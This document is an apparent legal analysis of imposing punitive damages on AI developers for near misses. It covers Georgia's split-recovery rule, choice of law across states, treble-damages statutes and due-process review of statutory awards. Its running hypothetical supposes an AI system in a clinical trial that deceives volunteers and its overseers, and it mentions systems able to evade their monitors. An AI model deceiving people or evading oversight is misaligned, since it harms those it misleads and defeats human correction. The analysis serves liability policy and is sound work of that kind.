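Suppose a court treats the AI system in the clinical trial as a product, which would lift Georgia's cap, and the full $2 billion award survives. The Code of Georgia's *Punitive damages* (2024) gives the treasury 75%, or $1.5 billion, less a proportionate part of the litigation costs and reasonable lawyers' fees. The trial judge decides what is reasonable. A third is a common fee, but a judge might balk at paying lawyers $667 million, so it is worth trying a much lower figure too:

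| | Fees and costs of one-third | Fees and costs of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and costs | $667 million | $100 million |
| State treasury | $1 billion | $1.425 billion |
| All 100 participants | $333 million | $475 million |
| Each participant | $3.3 million | $4.75 million |

Each participant would still receive at least 33 times her loss in punitive damages, so the state's share would not stop people from suing. Daughety and Reinganum found that split-recovery statutes need not reduce the number of lawsuits and can encourage lawyers to bring weaker ones.

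Smaller awards may leave plaintiffs too little reason to sue. In *Mack Trucks v. Conkle*, as published by Justia, a Georgia jury awarded $184,082 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. With fees of one-third, the 75% rule would leave about $333,000 of the punitive award for the plaintiffs' side. That may be enough in a case about a truck, but it may not be when the plaintiffs need several expert witnesses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and would have to pay for them if they lost. Justice Benham, in the same case, described punitive awards as "the financial incentive for private citizens to pursue vigorously contested claims." Weil's proposal depends on that incentive because no public official brings these suits.

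Another part of the Georgia statute could do more damage. In product cases, it allows only one punitive award against a defendant for any act or omission, however many claims arise from it. If one participant sued alone and won her $20 million, the other 99 could apparently recover no punitive damages in Georgia's courts, and the developer would pay only 1% of the target. The state would also lose most of the money it would have received, but it could not require the participants to sue together because it is not a party to the suit.

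Even a joint suit would probably settle. The state becomes a creditor only when the court issues a judgment, so it would get nothing from an earlier settlement. Leaving fees aside, a verdict certain to be $2 billion would cost the developer $2 billion but give the participants only $500 million. If they settled at the midpoint, the developer would pay $1.25 billion and the participants would get two and a half times what the verdict would have given them. To make the developer expect to pay $2 billion, the threatened award would have to be $3.2 billion, or 320 times the participants' losses.

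## Which state's law applies when an AI developer is sued in many states?

Suppose an AI developer incorporated in Delaware trained its system in California and decided there to release it, and the system injured clinical trial participants in Virginia, Texas and Washington. Virginia law would limit punitive damages to $350,000, while California law has no cap. Washington law would allow no punitive damages unless a statute authorized them. A court has to choose one of these laws, and states have different rules for choosing, so the maximum award can differ greatly between two people with the same injury.

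### How courts choose

Almost all courts once applied the law of the place of injury. The *1st Restatement of the Conflict of Laws on Torts* places a wrong in the state where "the last event necessary to make an actor liable" occurs. For a harmful drug, that is the state where the drug takes effect, even if the patient swallowed it somewhere else. More than forty US jurisdictions have abandoned this rule, according to *Plaintiff's Choice of Law in Cross-Border Tort Conflicts* (Symeonides 2024), but Virginia still follows it.

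Texas and Washington instead use the 1971 Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the issue. A judge considers where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship was centered. The judge then asks which state's policies the choice would serve.

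California uses a form of interest analysis called comparative impairment, according to the American Law Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022). The court first determines which states have a real interest in applying their own law. If more than one does, it applies the law of the state whose policy would be harmed most if its law were not applied.

Many courts choose the governing law separately for each disputed issue, so one state's law can govern compensation while another's governs punitive damages. Lawyers call this result dépeçage. Skadden's *Punitive Damages and Choice of Law* (2015) argues that it suits punitive damages particularly well, because compensation is about the plaintiff's injury and punishment is about the defendant's conduct. The place of conduct therefore usually matters more for punitive damages than for the rest of the case.

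### The Chicago air crash

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine shortly after leaving O'Hare airport and crashed, killing all 271 people aboard and two on the ground. Families filed 118 wrongful-death suits in five states and Puerto Rico. Many wanted punitive damages from the airline and from the plane's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. The relevant states disagreed about whether the families could have them:

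| Defendant | Place of alleged misconduct | Headquarters | Crash site |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas | California: no | Missouri: yes | Illinois: no |
| American Airlines | Oklahoma: yes | New York: no | Illinois: no |

The trial judge applied the law of each company's headquarters state, which left only McDonnell Douglas facing punitive damages. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled out punitive damages against both companies in *In Re Air Crash Disaster Near Chicago, Illinois on May 25, 1979* (Sprecher, 1981). It reasoned that the headquarters state and the state where the misconduct occurred had equally strong interests, because states allow punitive damages to deter misconduct and refuse them to protect companies that bring jobs and taxes. For each defendant, one of these states allowed punitive damages and the other did not, so the court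 applied the law of Illinois, where the plane crashed. It reached the same result under California's comparative impairment test.

The court gave no weight to the victims' home states, because their interest ends once the victims have full compensation. It considered only where each company was headquartered on the day of the crash. American moved from New York to Texas that summer, and Sprecher did not want companies to escape punitive damages by moving before trial.

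The table lists California as a "no" because these were wrongful-death claims, in which relatives sue over their own losses. California does not allow punitive damages in those claims, though it does in a survival action, which continues the dead person's own claim. If the drug in Weil's example killed a participant, California law might therefore be less generous to her family than its lack of a cap suggests.

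### Why a California developer is an easier case

The Chicago court needed a tiebreaker because each company had its headquarters in one state and allegedly misbehaved in another. A court would not face that tie with an AI developer that is based in California and makes its release decisions there. The developer's incorporation in Delaware would probably matter little, because Sprecher gave no weight to the states where the two companies were incorporated and Delaware has no general cap on punitive damages.

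The closest precedent is *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (Grosse, 2009), which upheld the use of California's punitive damages law for an injury in Washington, because it was in California that the company found a software defect and decided not to warn anyone. In 1998, a designer at Edwards, a California company, recorded a flaw in its heart monitors' software that could disable their safety features. After a catheter caught fire during an operation in Japan in 2002, the company decided to remove the software only from monitors that came in for repair. Two years later, a monitor that had never needed repair burned Paramjit Singh's heart during surgery in Washington. A jury awarded his family $31.75 million in compensation and $8.35 million in punitive damages.

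Washington's Supreme Court confirmed this approach in October 2025 in *Erickson v. Pharmacia* (Stephens 2025). Three teachers had fallen ill after working in a school that contained PCBs, toxic chemicals made by the old Monsanto company. The court applied Missouri law and upheld $45 million in punitive damages for each teacher. Monsanto's factories were in Alabama and Illinois, but it ran its sales, marketing and research into the chemicals' hazards from Missouri. By analogy, an AI developer probably could not avoid California law just by training its model in a Texas data center.

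However, the plaintiffs would have to focus on the decision to release the system. In *Barr v. Interbay Citizens Bank* (1981), a Florida lender hired agents in Nevada to repossess a car in Washington. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply Florida's punitive damages law because the complaint was about how the agents took the car, not the lender's decision to take it. An AI developer could similarly argue that the wrong in the clinical trial was the system's deception of volunteers in Washington. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they had records showing that people in California discovered that the system deceived its overseers and released it anyway.

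Washington's courts have also refused to let an out-of-state cap protect a local company. In *Johnson v. Spider Staging Corp.* (1976), a scaffold made in Washington collapsed in Kansas and killed a man. Kansas capped wrongful-death damages at $50,000, but the court thought the cap existed to protect Kansas defendants, so Kansas had no interest in applying it to Washington companies. The same reasoning would keep Virginia's cap from protecting a California developer, at least in a court that uses interest analysis.

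These cases are fairly typical. Symeonides examined 41 cross-border cases in which the state where the defendant acted had a stricter rule about conduct than the state where the injury occurred. Courts applied the stricter rule in 34 of them. The count excludes states that kept the place-of-injury rule, and Symeonides's broader argument does not cover product liability suits.

Applying these methods to the California developer gives roughly the following results:

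| Where the plaintiffs sue | Method | Punitive damages law likely to apply | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, after an injury there | Place of injury | Virginia | $350,000 |
| Texas, after an injury there | Most significant relationship | California, or Texas if its cap statute controls | None, or Texas's cap |
| Washington, after an injury there | Most significant relationship | California | None |
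| California, wherever the injury occurred | Comparative impairment | California | None |

The outcome is hardest to predict in Texas. The Second Restatement requires a court to follow its own legislature's instructions about choice of law, and Texas's cap statute applies to any action in which a claimant seeks damages. The developer would argue that this wording covers every tort suit in a Texas court, even one about a decision made in California.

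A Virginia participant would do best to sue in California, where the developer is based, because courts there have jurisdiction over it regardless of where it caused harm. She could not usually choose Washington, because the developer is not based there and she was injured elsewhere. If California law applied, she would also have to meet its requirements, including proof of malice, fraud or oppression.

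Choosing the law separately for each issue can also help defendants. Rachel Weil (2021), who writes about drug and device litigation, describes a case in which a patient had a filter implanted in Pennsylvania and was injured in Oregon. The manufacturer, which had designed the filter in Arizona, persuaded a federal court to apply Pennsylvania law to liability and Arizona law to punitive damages.

### Louisiana's rule and the new Restatement

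Louisiana's legislature replaced this kind of balancing with a fixed rule. Under *Louisiana Civil Code Tit. VII, Art. 3546. Punitive damages* (FindLaw, 2023), a Louisiana court can award punitive damages only if the law of at least two of three places authorizes them: where the conduct happened, where the injury happened, and where the defendant was domiciled. If a developer is domiciled in California and the conduct happened there, California counts as two of the three, so someone injured in Louisiana could seek punitive damages even though Louisiana seldom allows them.

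Symeonides, who drafted this rule, admits that he "bowed to political pressure" in making it more conservative than the case law. Oregon's code, which he also drafted, treats punitive damages like compensation.

The American Law Institute is writing its third Restatement on choice of law. Its members approved a draft torts chapter in 2023, and according to the project page, *Conflict of Laws* (2015), approved drafts represent the institute's position until the official text appears. Published accounts of the section on punitive damages differ. Symeonides quotes it as a two-out-of-three rule like Louisiana's. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Warning Sign* describes it as applying whichever law governs liability. Kermit Roosevelt, the law professor in charge of the draft, described it the same way in a brief to the Washington Supreme Court.

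The two-out-of-three rule would allow punitive damages against an AI developer based in California. But if the law that governs liability also governs punitive damages, the draft's rule for products would usually apply the law of the state where the first end user received the product, if the plaintiff lives or was injured there. Washington participants injured by a system delivered to a Washington drug company would then get no punitive damages, and Virginia's cap would limit awards to Virginians in the same position.

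Roosevelt (2025) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Kermit Roosevelt III in Support of Respondent* that applying different states' laws to different issues in one case can produce a result neither state wanted. In *Erickson*, the trial court let jurors award punitive damages for failure to warn people after the sale. Missouri does not recognize that claim, and Washington does not allow punitive damages for it. The objection is reasonable and could apply to AI if a court took strict liability from one state's law and punitive damages from another's. The Washington Supreme Court nevertheless kept its existing approach.

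Hoversten (2018), in *Punishment but Not a Penalty*, goes further and argues that courts may not award punitive damages under another state's law at all. If courts agreed, the Washington participants would have to sue in California to benefit from California's law.

### One federal judge, several states' rules

Suits between citizens of different states often end up in federal court. Under *Klaxon Co. v. Stentor Electric* (1941), a federal court hearing such a suit must use the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. In *Valadez v. Valdez LLC* (2025), for example, a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas applied Texas's most-significant-relationship test to a suit over deaths involving an out-of-state truck driver.

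Federal courts can also transfer related cases to one judge for pretrial work. Each case normally keeps the choice-of-law rules of the state where it was filed, under *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), so Sprecher had to apply the rules of each place where families had sued over the Chicago crash.

Suppose 30 trial participants sue in Virginia, 30 in Texas and 40 in Washington, and one federal judge handles all the cases. Under Weil's formula, each should receive $20 million in punitive damages. If Virginia's cap applies once to its whole group and the Texas plaintiffs are limited to twice their economic losses, the developer owes about $806 million, or 40% of the $2 billion target. If Texas's choice-of-law rules select California law instead, the total rises to about $1.4 billion. If all 100 had sued in California, no cap would have reduced the award.

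### Terms of service

A developer's terms of service may choose a state's law or require arbitration, a private process that replaces going to court. These terms generally bind the users who accept them. The drug company in Weil's example might have to arbitrate a claim for its own losses, but the clinical trial participants never agreed to the developer's terms and could still sue. Some people closely connected to a contract can be bound without agreeing to it, such as those who sue to enforce its promises.

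A contract clause specifying which state's law applies may be worded too narrowly to cover injury claims, and even one that covers them may not settle whether punitive damages are available. In *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995), an investment contract specified New York law, which did not let arbitrators award punitive damages. The US Supreme Court still upheld the arbitrators' award of punitive damages because the contract did not clearly exclude them.

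Arbitration would matter most if an AI system did a little harm to each of many of its own users. Terms of service can require each user to bring a claim alone, and few people would find that worthwhile over a $1,000 loss. A state statute could forbid users from waiving its remedies, but the Federal Arbitration Act would override a state ban on arbitration clauses.

### Can a state punish conduct elsewhere?

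In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that his new car had been repainted before he bought it. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying the loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold across the country. Alabama's highest court halved the award, but the US Supreme Court held that even the reduced amount was unconstitutional. It said Alabama could not punish BMW for sales in other states that were lawful where they occurred and did not affect Alabama or its residents. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Court added that a state generally has no legitimate interest in punishing even unlawful acts outside its borders.

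This is a serious problem for a state that wants to charge an out-of-state developer for the full risk of a national catastrophe. Under Weil's formula, as in the jury's calculation in *Gore*, one plaintiff's award depends largely on harm to people elsewhere. The problem would be worse if a statute imposed punitive damages without fault, because the developer could argue that its release was lawful in the state where it decided on the release.

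California has a stronger position against a California developer because it would be punishing a decision made within the state. It would still be subject to *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), which bars juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people who are not in the lawsuit.

### Could one state set the price of risk?

A California law authorizing larger punitive awards could have nearly nationwide effect, as long as the leading developers stay in the state. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so the prospect of a $2 billion award in California would affect how carefully it tests a model that will also be used in Virginia. Plaintiffs elsewhere could sue in California, and courts in states such as Washington would often apply California law.

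A developer could move its headquarters and release decisions to Virginia before its next major release, and the Chicago court's rule against late moves would not prevent this. Washington's courts would then have little reason to apply California law, and Virginia plaintiffs would face Virginia's cap on punitive damages.

Moving would not protect the developer everywhere. Symeonides found 48 cases in which the law of the state of injury was more favorable to the victim, and courts applied that law in 43. Horvitz & Levy recount that a federal judge applied New York's uncapped punitive damages law after a 2009 plane crash near Buffalo killed 50 people. The airline, Colgan, had ties to Virginia, but Holland & Knight (2011) report that the judge thought Virginia's interest was much weaker because the airline had moved its headquarters to Tennessee.

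New York courts would still have trouble making a Virginia developer pay the whole $2 billion. If they could count only the risk to New York residents, about 6% of the US population, the target award would fall to roughly $120 million. Courts in other states without caps on punitive damages could award damages for the risk to their own residents, but only if the AI system also injured someone there. Courts in a developer's home state can plausibly count much more of the risk, so large awards in California would give developers a reason to leave unless Congress makes the rule uniform.

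## Are treble-damages statutes a workable template?

Many American statutes already provide multiple damages, usually two or three times the proven loss, for wrongs such as price-fixing and defrauding the government. A similar statute for AI might avoid some state limits on punitive damages, but the usual multipliers are far too small for Weil's purposes. Tripling the losses in the clinical-trial example gives a total of $30 million, while charging the developer for the whole risk would take $2.01 billion, or 201 times the losses. A legislature could choose a larger multiplier, but one that suited this case would be badly wrong for others.

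### Five existing statutes

The Clayton Act of 1914, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets people recover "threefold the damages" that an antitrust violation does to their business or property. The civil racketeering statute (RICO), in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, uses almost the same words. The False Claims Act, in *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2020), covers people who cheat the federal government. Patent law lets judges increase damages for infringement, and chapter 93A of Massachusetts law multiplies damages for some unfair or deceptive business practices.

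| Statute | Trigger | Is the multiplier automatic? | What it multiplies | Who may sue | Lawyers' fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton Act | Antitrust violation | Yes, three times | Loss to business or property | Anyone with such a loss, including the US government | Added for private plaintiffs |
| RICO | Racketeering violation | Yes, three times | Loss to business or property | Anyone with such a loss | Added |
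| False Claims Act | Knowingly false claim | Yes, three times, or as little as two for prompt self-reporting | The government's loss | The attorney general or a whistleblower | Added for whistleblowers |
| Patent Act | Infringement, usually willful | No, the judge may go up to three times | Infringement damages | Patent owner | Added in exceptional cases |
| Massachusetts chapter 93A | Willful or knowing violation, or bad-faith refusal to settle | Yes, two to three times | Judgment on all claims from the same events | Injured consumers, alone or as a class | Added for any violation |

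Trial participants could not use the Clayton Act or RICO to triple damages for pain, because pain is not a loss to business or property. An AI statute would have to expressly cover bodily injury.

The choice of trigger would probably be more contentious. Congress made triple damages mandatory for all patent infringement in 1793 but gave judges discretion in 1836. In *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), the US Supreme Court explained that the change was made because it had seemed unjust to treat people who infringed in good faith like a "wanton and malicious pirate." Weil wants to multiply damages even against an AI developer that took every known precaution, and legislators might find that unjust too.

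The False Claims Act offers a compromise. A defendant acts "knowingly" if it deliberately ignores the truth or recklessly disregards it, so under a similar standard, executives at AI developers could not protect themselves by refusing to read their safety team's reports. The act also lets a court award double instead of triple damages if the defendant cooperates fully and reports its violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any case begins and before it knows of any investigation. A similar discount might persuade AI developers to disclose near misses that outsiders would never discover.

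The settlement rule in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9* would be a poor model. Consumers must usually send a written demand at least 30 days before suing. If the defendant replies in time with an offer that is reasonable for the injury "actually suffered," a consumer who refuses it can recover no more than the offer. An AI developer could offer each trial participant $100,000 and avoid the multiplier, even if its system had nearly caused a catastrophe.

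### Why legislatures chose multipliers

Some wrongs are hard to detect. Suppose a cartel overcharges its customers by $100 million, and the customers have a one-in-three chance of discovering it. Ordinary damages would cost the cartel about $33 million on average, so price-fixing would be profitable. Triple damages would raise that average to $100 million, which removes the profit.

Multipliers also encourage private people to enforce the law. A whistleblower who sues under the False Claims Act usually receives 15% to 30% of the proceeds, according to the U.S. Code. If the government lost $10 million and the whistleblower took 30%, ordinary damages would leave the government with $7 million, and triple damages would leave it with $21 million. In *Cook County v. Chandler* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the whistleblower's share as one reason the multiplier partly compensates the government.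 An AI statute could likewise reward an employee who revealed a near miss that the potential victims had not noticed.

A fixed multiplier should also be more predictable than a jury's choice of punishment. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court said that the median punitive award was smaller than the compensation, and that the real problem was the awards' unpredictability. But *The Incoherence of Punishment in Antitrust Law* (2003) argues that antitrust still produces unpredictable results and occasional windfalls despite mandatory trebling. A multiplier fixes only the ratio of the award to the loss, so it magnifies any disagreement about the size of the loss. If one expert puts the loss at $5 million and another at $20 million, trebling widens the gap from $15 million to $45 million.

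The cartel example also shows why a multiplier of three does not carry over to catastrophes. Trebling can work against cartels because undetected cartels do roughly as much harm as the ones customers discover. But a near miss does a tiny fraction of the harm that the catastrophe would have done, and that fraction varies from case to case.

### Are multiple damages punitive?

Courts do not treat all multiple damages alike. In *PacifiCare v. Book* (2003), doctors sued health care organizations under RICO, and their contracts barred arbitrators from awarding punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court found it unclear whether that ban covered treble damages, because its earlier cases had placed some treble-damages statutes closer to compensation and others closer to punishment.

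State limits on punitive damages do not necessarily apply, even when damages have a punitive purpose. Ralph Andrews, a sales representative in Indiana, sued Mor/Ryde International for unpaid commissions. A state statute made companies that withheld commissions in bad faith liable for "exemplary damages" of up to three times the amount owed. An appeals court held that Indiana's limits on punitive damages applied to these damages.

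The Indiana Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2014, in *Andrews v. Mor/Ryde International, Inc.* The court had already exempted triple damages for crime victims from the limits, although it considered them no less punitive in purpose than ordinary punitive damages. It reasoned that legislators had aimed the limits at open-ended jury awards under the common law, and were unlikely to expand a remedy in one statute while restricting it in another. Andrews therefore did not have to meet the clear and convincing standard, keep the award within the cap or give the state 75%.

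The Oregon Court of Appeals (2013) rejected a defendant's similar argument that a $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages applied. A statute protecting vulnerable people tripled the plaintiff's damages to $1.5 million, and the court upheld the award.

New York's highest court put more weight on the punitive purpose in *Rosbaugh v. Town of Lodi*, a case about a town that removed trees. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2025), the statute tripled damages unless the defendant had acted in good faith. The court took this exception as a sign that the tripling was punitive, and New York does not allow punitive damages against municipalities, so the town did not have to pay the extra damages. The ruling did not involve a cap on punitive damages, and New York has no general cap, but a developer in a state with one could use the same reasoning to argue that it applies. The argument would be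 weaker if the AI statute multiplied damages whether or not the developer acted in good faith.

*Halo* shows that damages can have a punitive purpose without requiring a higher standard of proof either. The Supreme Court described increased patent damages as punishment for egregious conduct, but refused to require clear and convincing evidence because the patent statute does not mention that standard. It also rejected a rule that let infringers avoid increased damages by presenting a reasonable defense at trial, even if they had not thought of that defense when they infringed. Under that rule, an appeals court had thrown out the tripling of a $76.1 million award against the medical device company Zimmer.

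If Indiana created a claim with a 201-times multiplier for AI, *Andrews* would give the trial participants a good argument for keeping the whole $2.01 billion. The argument would be weaker if the statute only added a multiplier to ordinary negligence suits. The court decided *Andrews* as it did partly because the common law did not allow punitive damages for unpaid commissions, whereas it already allows them for reckless injury.

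A treble-damages statute might even leave plaintiffs worse off if it did not say whether they could also seek ordinary punitive damages. In *Bullman v. D & R Lumber* (1995), the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals held that landowners can recover both triple damages and punitive damages for stolen timber. The Vermont Supreme Court did not allow both in *State v. Singer*, and the Oregon Court of Appeals treated triple damages as a replacement for common-law punitive damages in *Harris v. Wright* (1986). Oregon has no general cap on punitive damages, so a treble-damages statute for AI could reduce the maximum the participants could seek there from about $2 billion to $30 million.

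### What a fixed multiplier does to the clinical trial

Trebling would add $20 million to the participants' compensation, but Ohio's cap already allows that much in punitive damages. A treble-damages statute in Ohio could make the money easier to win, but it would not raise the maximum.

A multiplier of 201 would produce the right total in this case. But suppose the system deceived fewer people, or the drug was less harmful, so that the participants lost only $1 million. The system was just as likely to cause a catastrophe, so the developer should still pay $2 billion on top of compensation:

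| Participants' total loss | Three times the loss | 201 times the loss | Total needed to cover the risk | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3 million | $201 million | $2.001 billion | 2,001 |
| $10 million | $30 million | $2.01 billion | $2.01 billion | 201 |
| $100 million | $300 million | $20.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 21 |

With a fixed multiplier, what the developer owes depends on the harm that happened, which can vary even when the risk of catastrophe stays the same. A multiplier of 201 would also be far too high for ordinary mistakes. If a billing chatbot overcharged customers by $10 million, its developer would owe $2.01 billion, even if the chatbot could not have caused a catastrophe.

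A fixed multiplier would also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose a $50 million safety measure would halve the risk of catastrophe but do nothing to prevent the deception of volunteers. The measure would be worth $1 billion to the public, but a developer that expected to pay a multiple of the volunteers' losses would save nothing in damages by adopting it. Under Weil's formula, the developer would save $1 billion in punitive damages if the jury estimated the remaining risk correctly.

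### Comparing four designs

Legislators could instead ask juries to apply Weil's formula, let the system's capabilities determine the award, or fix a sum for each violation:

| Design | Accuracy | Predictability | What the plaintiffs must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | Poor, because it follows the actual loss | Good, once the loss is known | Liability and loss |
| Capability tiers | Fair if each tier sets a sum, poor if it sets a multiplier | Good if developers know the tests before release | What the system could do when the developer released it |
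| Expected-cost formula | Best if the estimates are sound | Poor | The chance and cost of a catastrophe, and how closely each injury relates to it |
| Fixed sum per violation | Depends on what counts as a violation | Good if the statute defines it clearly | The violation, but not the amount of loss |

Of these designs, only the formula is meant to measure the risk itself. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests that evaluators examine specific routes to catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the system was capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if it could. The total expected harm across these routes would be a minimum figure, because evaluators may have missed others.

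The results can depend heavily on the smallest probabilities. Weil gave AXRP the example of a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the expected cost is $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Almost the whole award would therefore depend on whether jurors believed the one-in-a-million figure. A statute could fix the value of a life, which tort judgments tend to put lower than regulators do, but it could not remove the disagreement about probability.

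Jurors would find capability tiers easier to apply, because they would decide whether the system could, for example, evade its monitors or help build a biological weapon, but not how likely it was to do so. Harvard College reported that Weil already wants insurance requirements to grow with dangerous capabilities, so the same tests might be used to set both insurance requirements and damages. Tiers could also partly answer Trout's objection that punitive damages send developers a noisy signal, because a developer could test its system before release and learn what it might owe.

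The statute should set a fixed dollar award for each tier, because a multiplier would bring back the problem with the $1 million loss. Suppose one tier covers systems whose expected catastrophe cost is between $1 billion and $10 billion, and the statute sets the award at $3.2 billion. If evaluators put a system in the right tier, the award will be at most about 3.2 times too high or too low. By comparison, trebling produces an award 100 times too low in the clinical trial.

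Tiers based only on capability would ignore safeguards, which also affect risk. A developer with excellent safeguards would owe as much as a careless developer whose system had the same abilities, so developers would have less reason to pay for safeguards. The statute could offer a discount for safeguards that outside evaluators had tested before release, although jurors would then have to decide how well those safeguards worked.

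Fixed sums per violation can add up to a very large total if the statute counts small acts separately. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Peter Mackby* (2003), a clinic submitted 8,499 false claims to Medicare and received $331,078. At the time, the False Claims Act imposed triple damages plus a civil penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per claim. At the minimum rate, penalties on all the claims would have come to about $42.5 million, or 128 times what the clinic received. The government sought damages for only 1,459 of the claims, and those damages came to $174,454.92 after trebling.

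If an AI statute set damages at $1 million per violation, the award in the clinical trial could be $1 million or $2 billion, depending on whether the violation was the release of the system or each of 2,000 deceptive messages. The number of messages would also be a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since a system that deceives one person at a crucial moment may be more dangerous than one that sends thousands of misleading emails.

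It would make more sense to count each unsafe release as one violation and set the amount by the system's capability tier. The trial participants would then share $3.2 billion, or $32 million each, whether they had lost $1 million or $100 million. The total is more than the $2 billion risk in this example, but the plaintiffs would not have to prove that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 0.2%.

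## How closely do courts review damages fixed by statute?

A developer ordered to pay $3.2 billion for an unsafe release would argue that the amount violates the federal Constitution. How closely a court would examine that amount depends mainly on who chose it. Judges review a jury's punitive award fairly strictly but usually defer to a sum that a legislature fixed. Weil's formula doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the jury would determine the amount using a method set by the legislature.

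### Two tests for two kinds of award

Courts review a jury's punitive award under three guideposts from *BMW v. Gore*: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, which set the single-digit guideline, the Supreme Court also suggested that an award of more than four times compensatory damages might be close to the constitutional limit (Klotz 2024, *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*).

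The test for sums fixed by statute is much older. In 1915, an Arkansas railroad overcharged two sisters 66 cents each. State law entitled passengers to a penalty of $50 to $300 for each overcharge. Each sister won $75, about 114 times her loss, and the railroad objected that this was out of proportion to the damage.

In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Williams* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a statutory penalty against a railroad. The Court said such a penalty violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable." It refused to compare the penalty with one passenger's loss, because the legislature could base the amount on "the public wrong rather than the private injury," even though the passenger kept the money.

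The 1919 decision is very helpful to Weil's proposal, under which people injured in a near miss would receive money based mostly on the danger to everyone else. The decision lets a legislature design a penalty that way.

### Why courts defer to legislatures

The best-known modern explanation comes from the case of Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota, who shared 24 copyrighted songs online. Federal law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per song for willful infringement, without proof of actual loss. Three juries in turn awarded $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million. The trial judge then ruled that the Constitution allowed no more than $54,000, three times the statutory minimum.

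In *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, restored an award of $222,000, which was all the record companies were still seeking. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Thomas-Rasset, put the award at well over 4,000 times the actual damages, based on a price of about $2 per song.

The court gave two main reasons for not applying the *Gore* guideposts. First, the guideposts exist partly to give defendants fair notice of how severe a punishment could be, and a statute that states the range already does that. Second, the comparisons they require would make no sense, because statutory damages are meant for cases where actual harm is hard to calculate and are themselves the civil penalties for the conduct. The court therefore applied the 1919 test and deferred to Congress, which had raised the amounts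 in 1999 to deter online piracy. The trial judge had taken the limit of three times the minimum from other statutes, such as the antitrust laws, but the appeals court said Congress had chosen those multipliers for other problems and they did not set a constitutional maximum.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, also used the 1919 test in *Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum* (2013). It upheld a $675,000 award against a student who had shared 30 songs. A trial judge had earlier cut the award to $67,500 by applying the *Gore* guideposts.

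### Would a damages formula get the same deference?

Fair notice is a weak argument for Weil's formula. A developer reading the statute would know how the jury should calculate the award, but not how large it would be. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a jury that put the probability at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Thomas-Rasset's juries also disagreed, with per-song awards that differed by a factor of almost nine, but she could have looked up the most she might owe.

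Weil could reply that the developer has the test results, so it can do the calculation in advance better than anyone else. This would be persuasive if experts roughly agreed about catastrophic risk. They currently don't, so a developer could estimate carefully and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about what a jury would find.

A railroad case suggests that courts might care whether a defendant has to predict the jury's award. A South Dakota law doubled the damages a railroad owed if it had offered the property owner less than the jury later awarded. In *Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway v. Polt* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court found it unfair to make a defendant "guess rightly what a jury will find" or pay double. The comparison is imperfect, because South Dakota was in effect penalizing railroads for defending themselves in court, while an AI developer would be paying for a risk it created.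 But the developer would still have to guess the jury's number, with far more money at stake.

Courts also have less reason to defer to legislative judgment when damages are set by the formula. A legislature that adopts the formula has decided that developers should pay for expected harm, but not that $2 billion is a reasonable amount for a particular release. Setting a dollar amount for each capability tier would largely solve both problems. A maximum award would also help, but only if it were low enough to give developers useful information.

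### When small sums add up

Courts have been less deferential when a small statutory sum, multiplied by many violations, produces a very large total. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows $500 for each unlawful robocall. ViSalus, a marketing company, made about 1.85 million of them, and a trial judge ordered it to pay $925 million.

In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a total award of statutory damages can violate due process even if $500 per call is reasonable. It used the 1919 test and said that a total would fail "only very rarely." It told the trial judge to consider factors such as the company's culpability, the total award and the amount each person would receive. It also said that constitutional concerns are greater when a statute imposes strict liability and the plaintiffs cannot quantify any loss. Participants in Weil's clinical trial could quantify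 their losses, but Weil does want punitive damages to be available in strict liability cases.

According to the Congressional Research Service, other appeals courts have suggested that only the amount per violation matters. The Supreme Court declined to take the ViSalus case in 2023. The following February, the trial judge postponed the constitutional question and invited class members to submit claims. The judge expected no constitutional problem if 15% or fewer submitted them, which would cost ViSalus at most $139 million. Klotz objects that the judge never explained why that amount would be acceptable.

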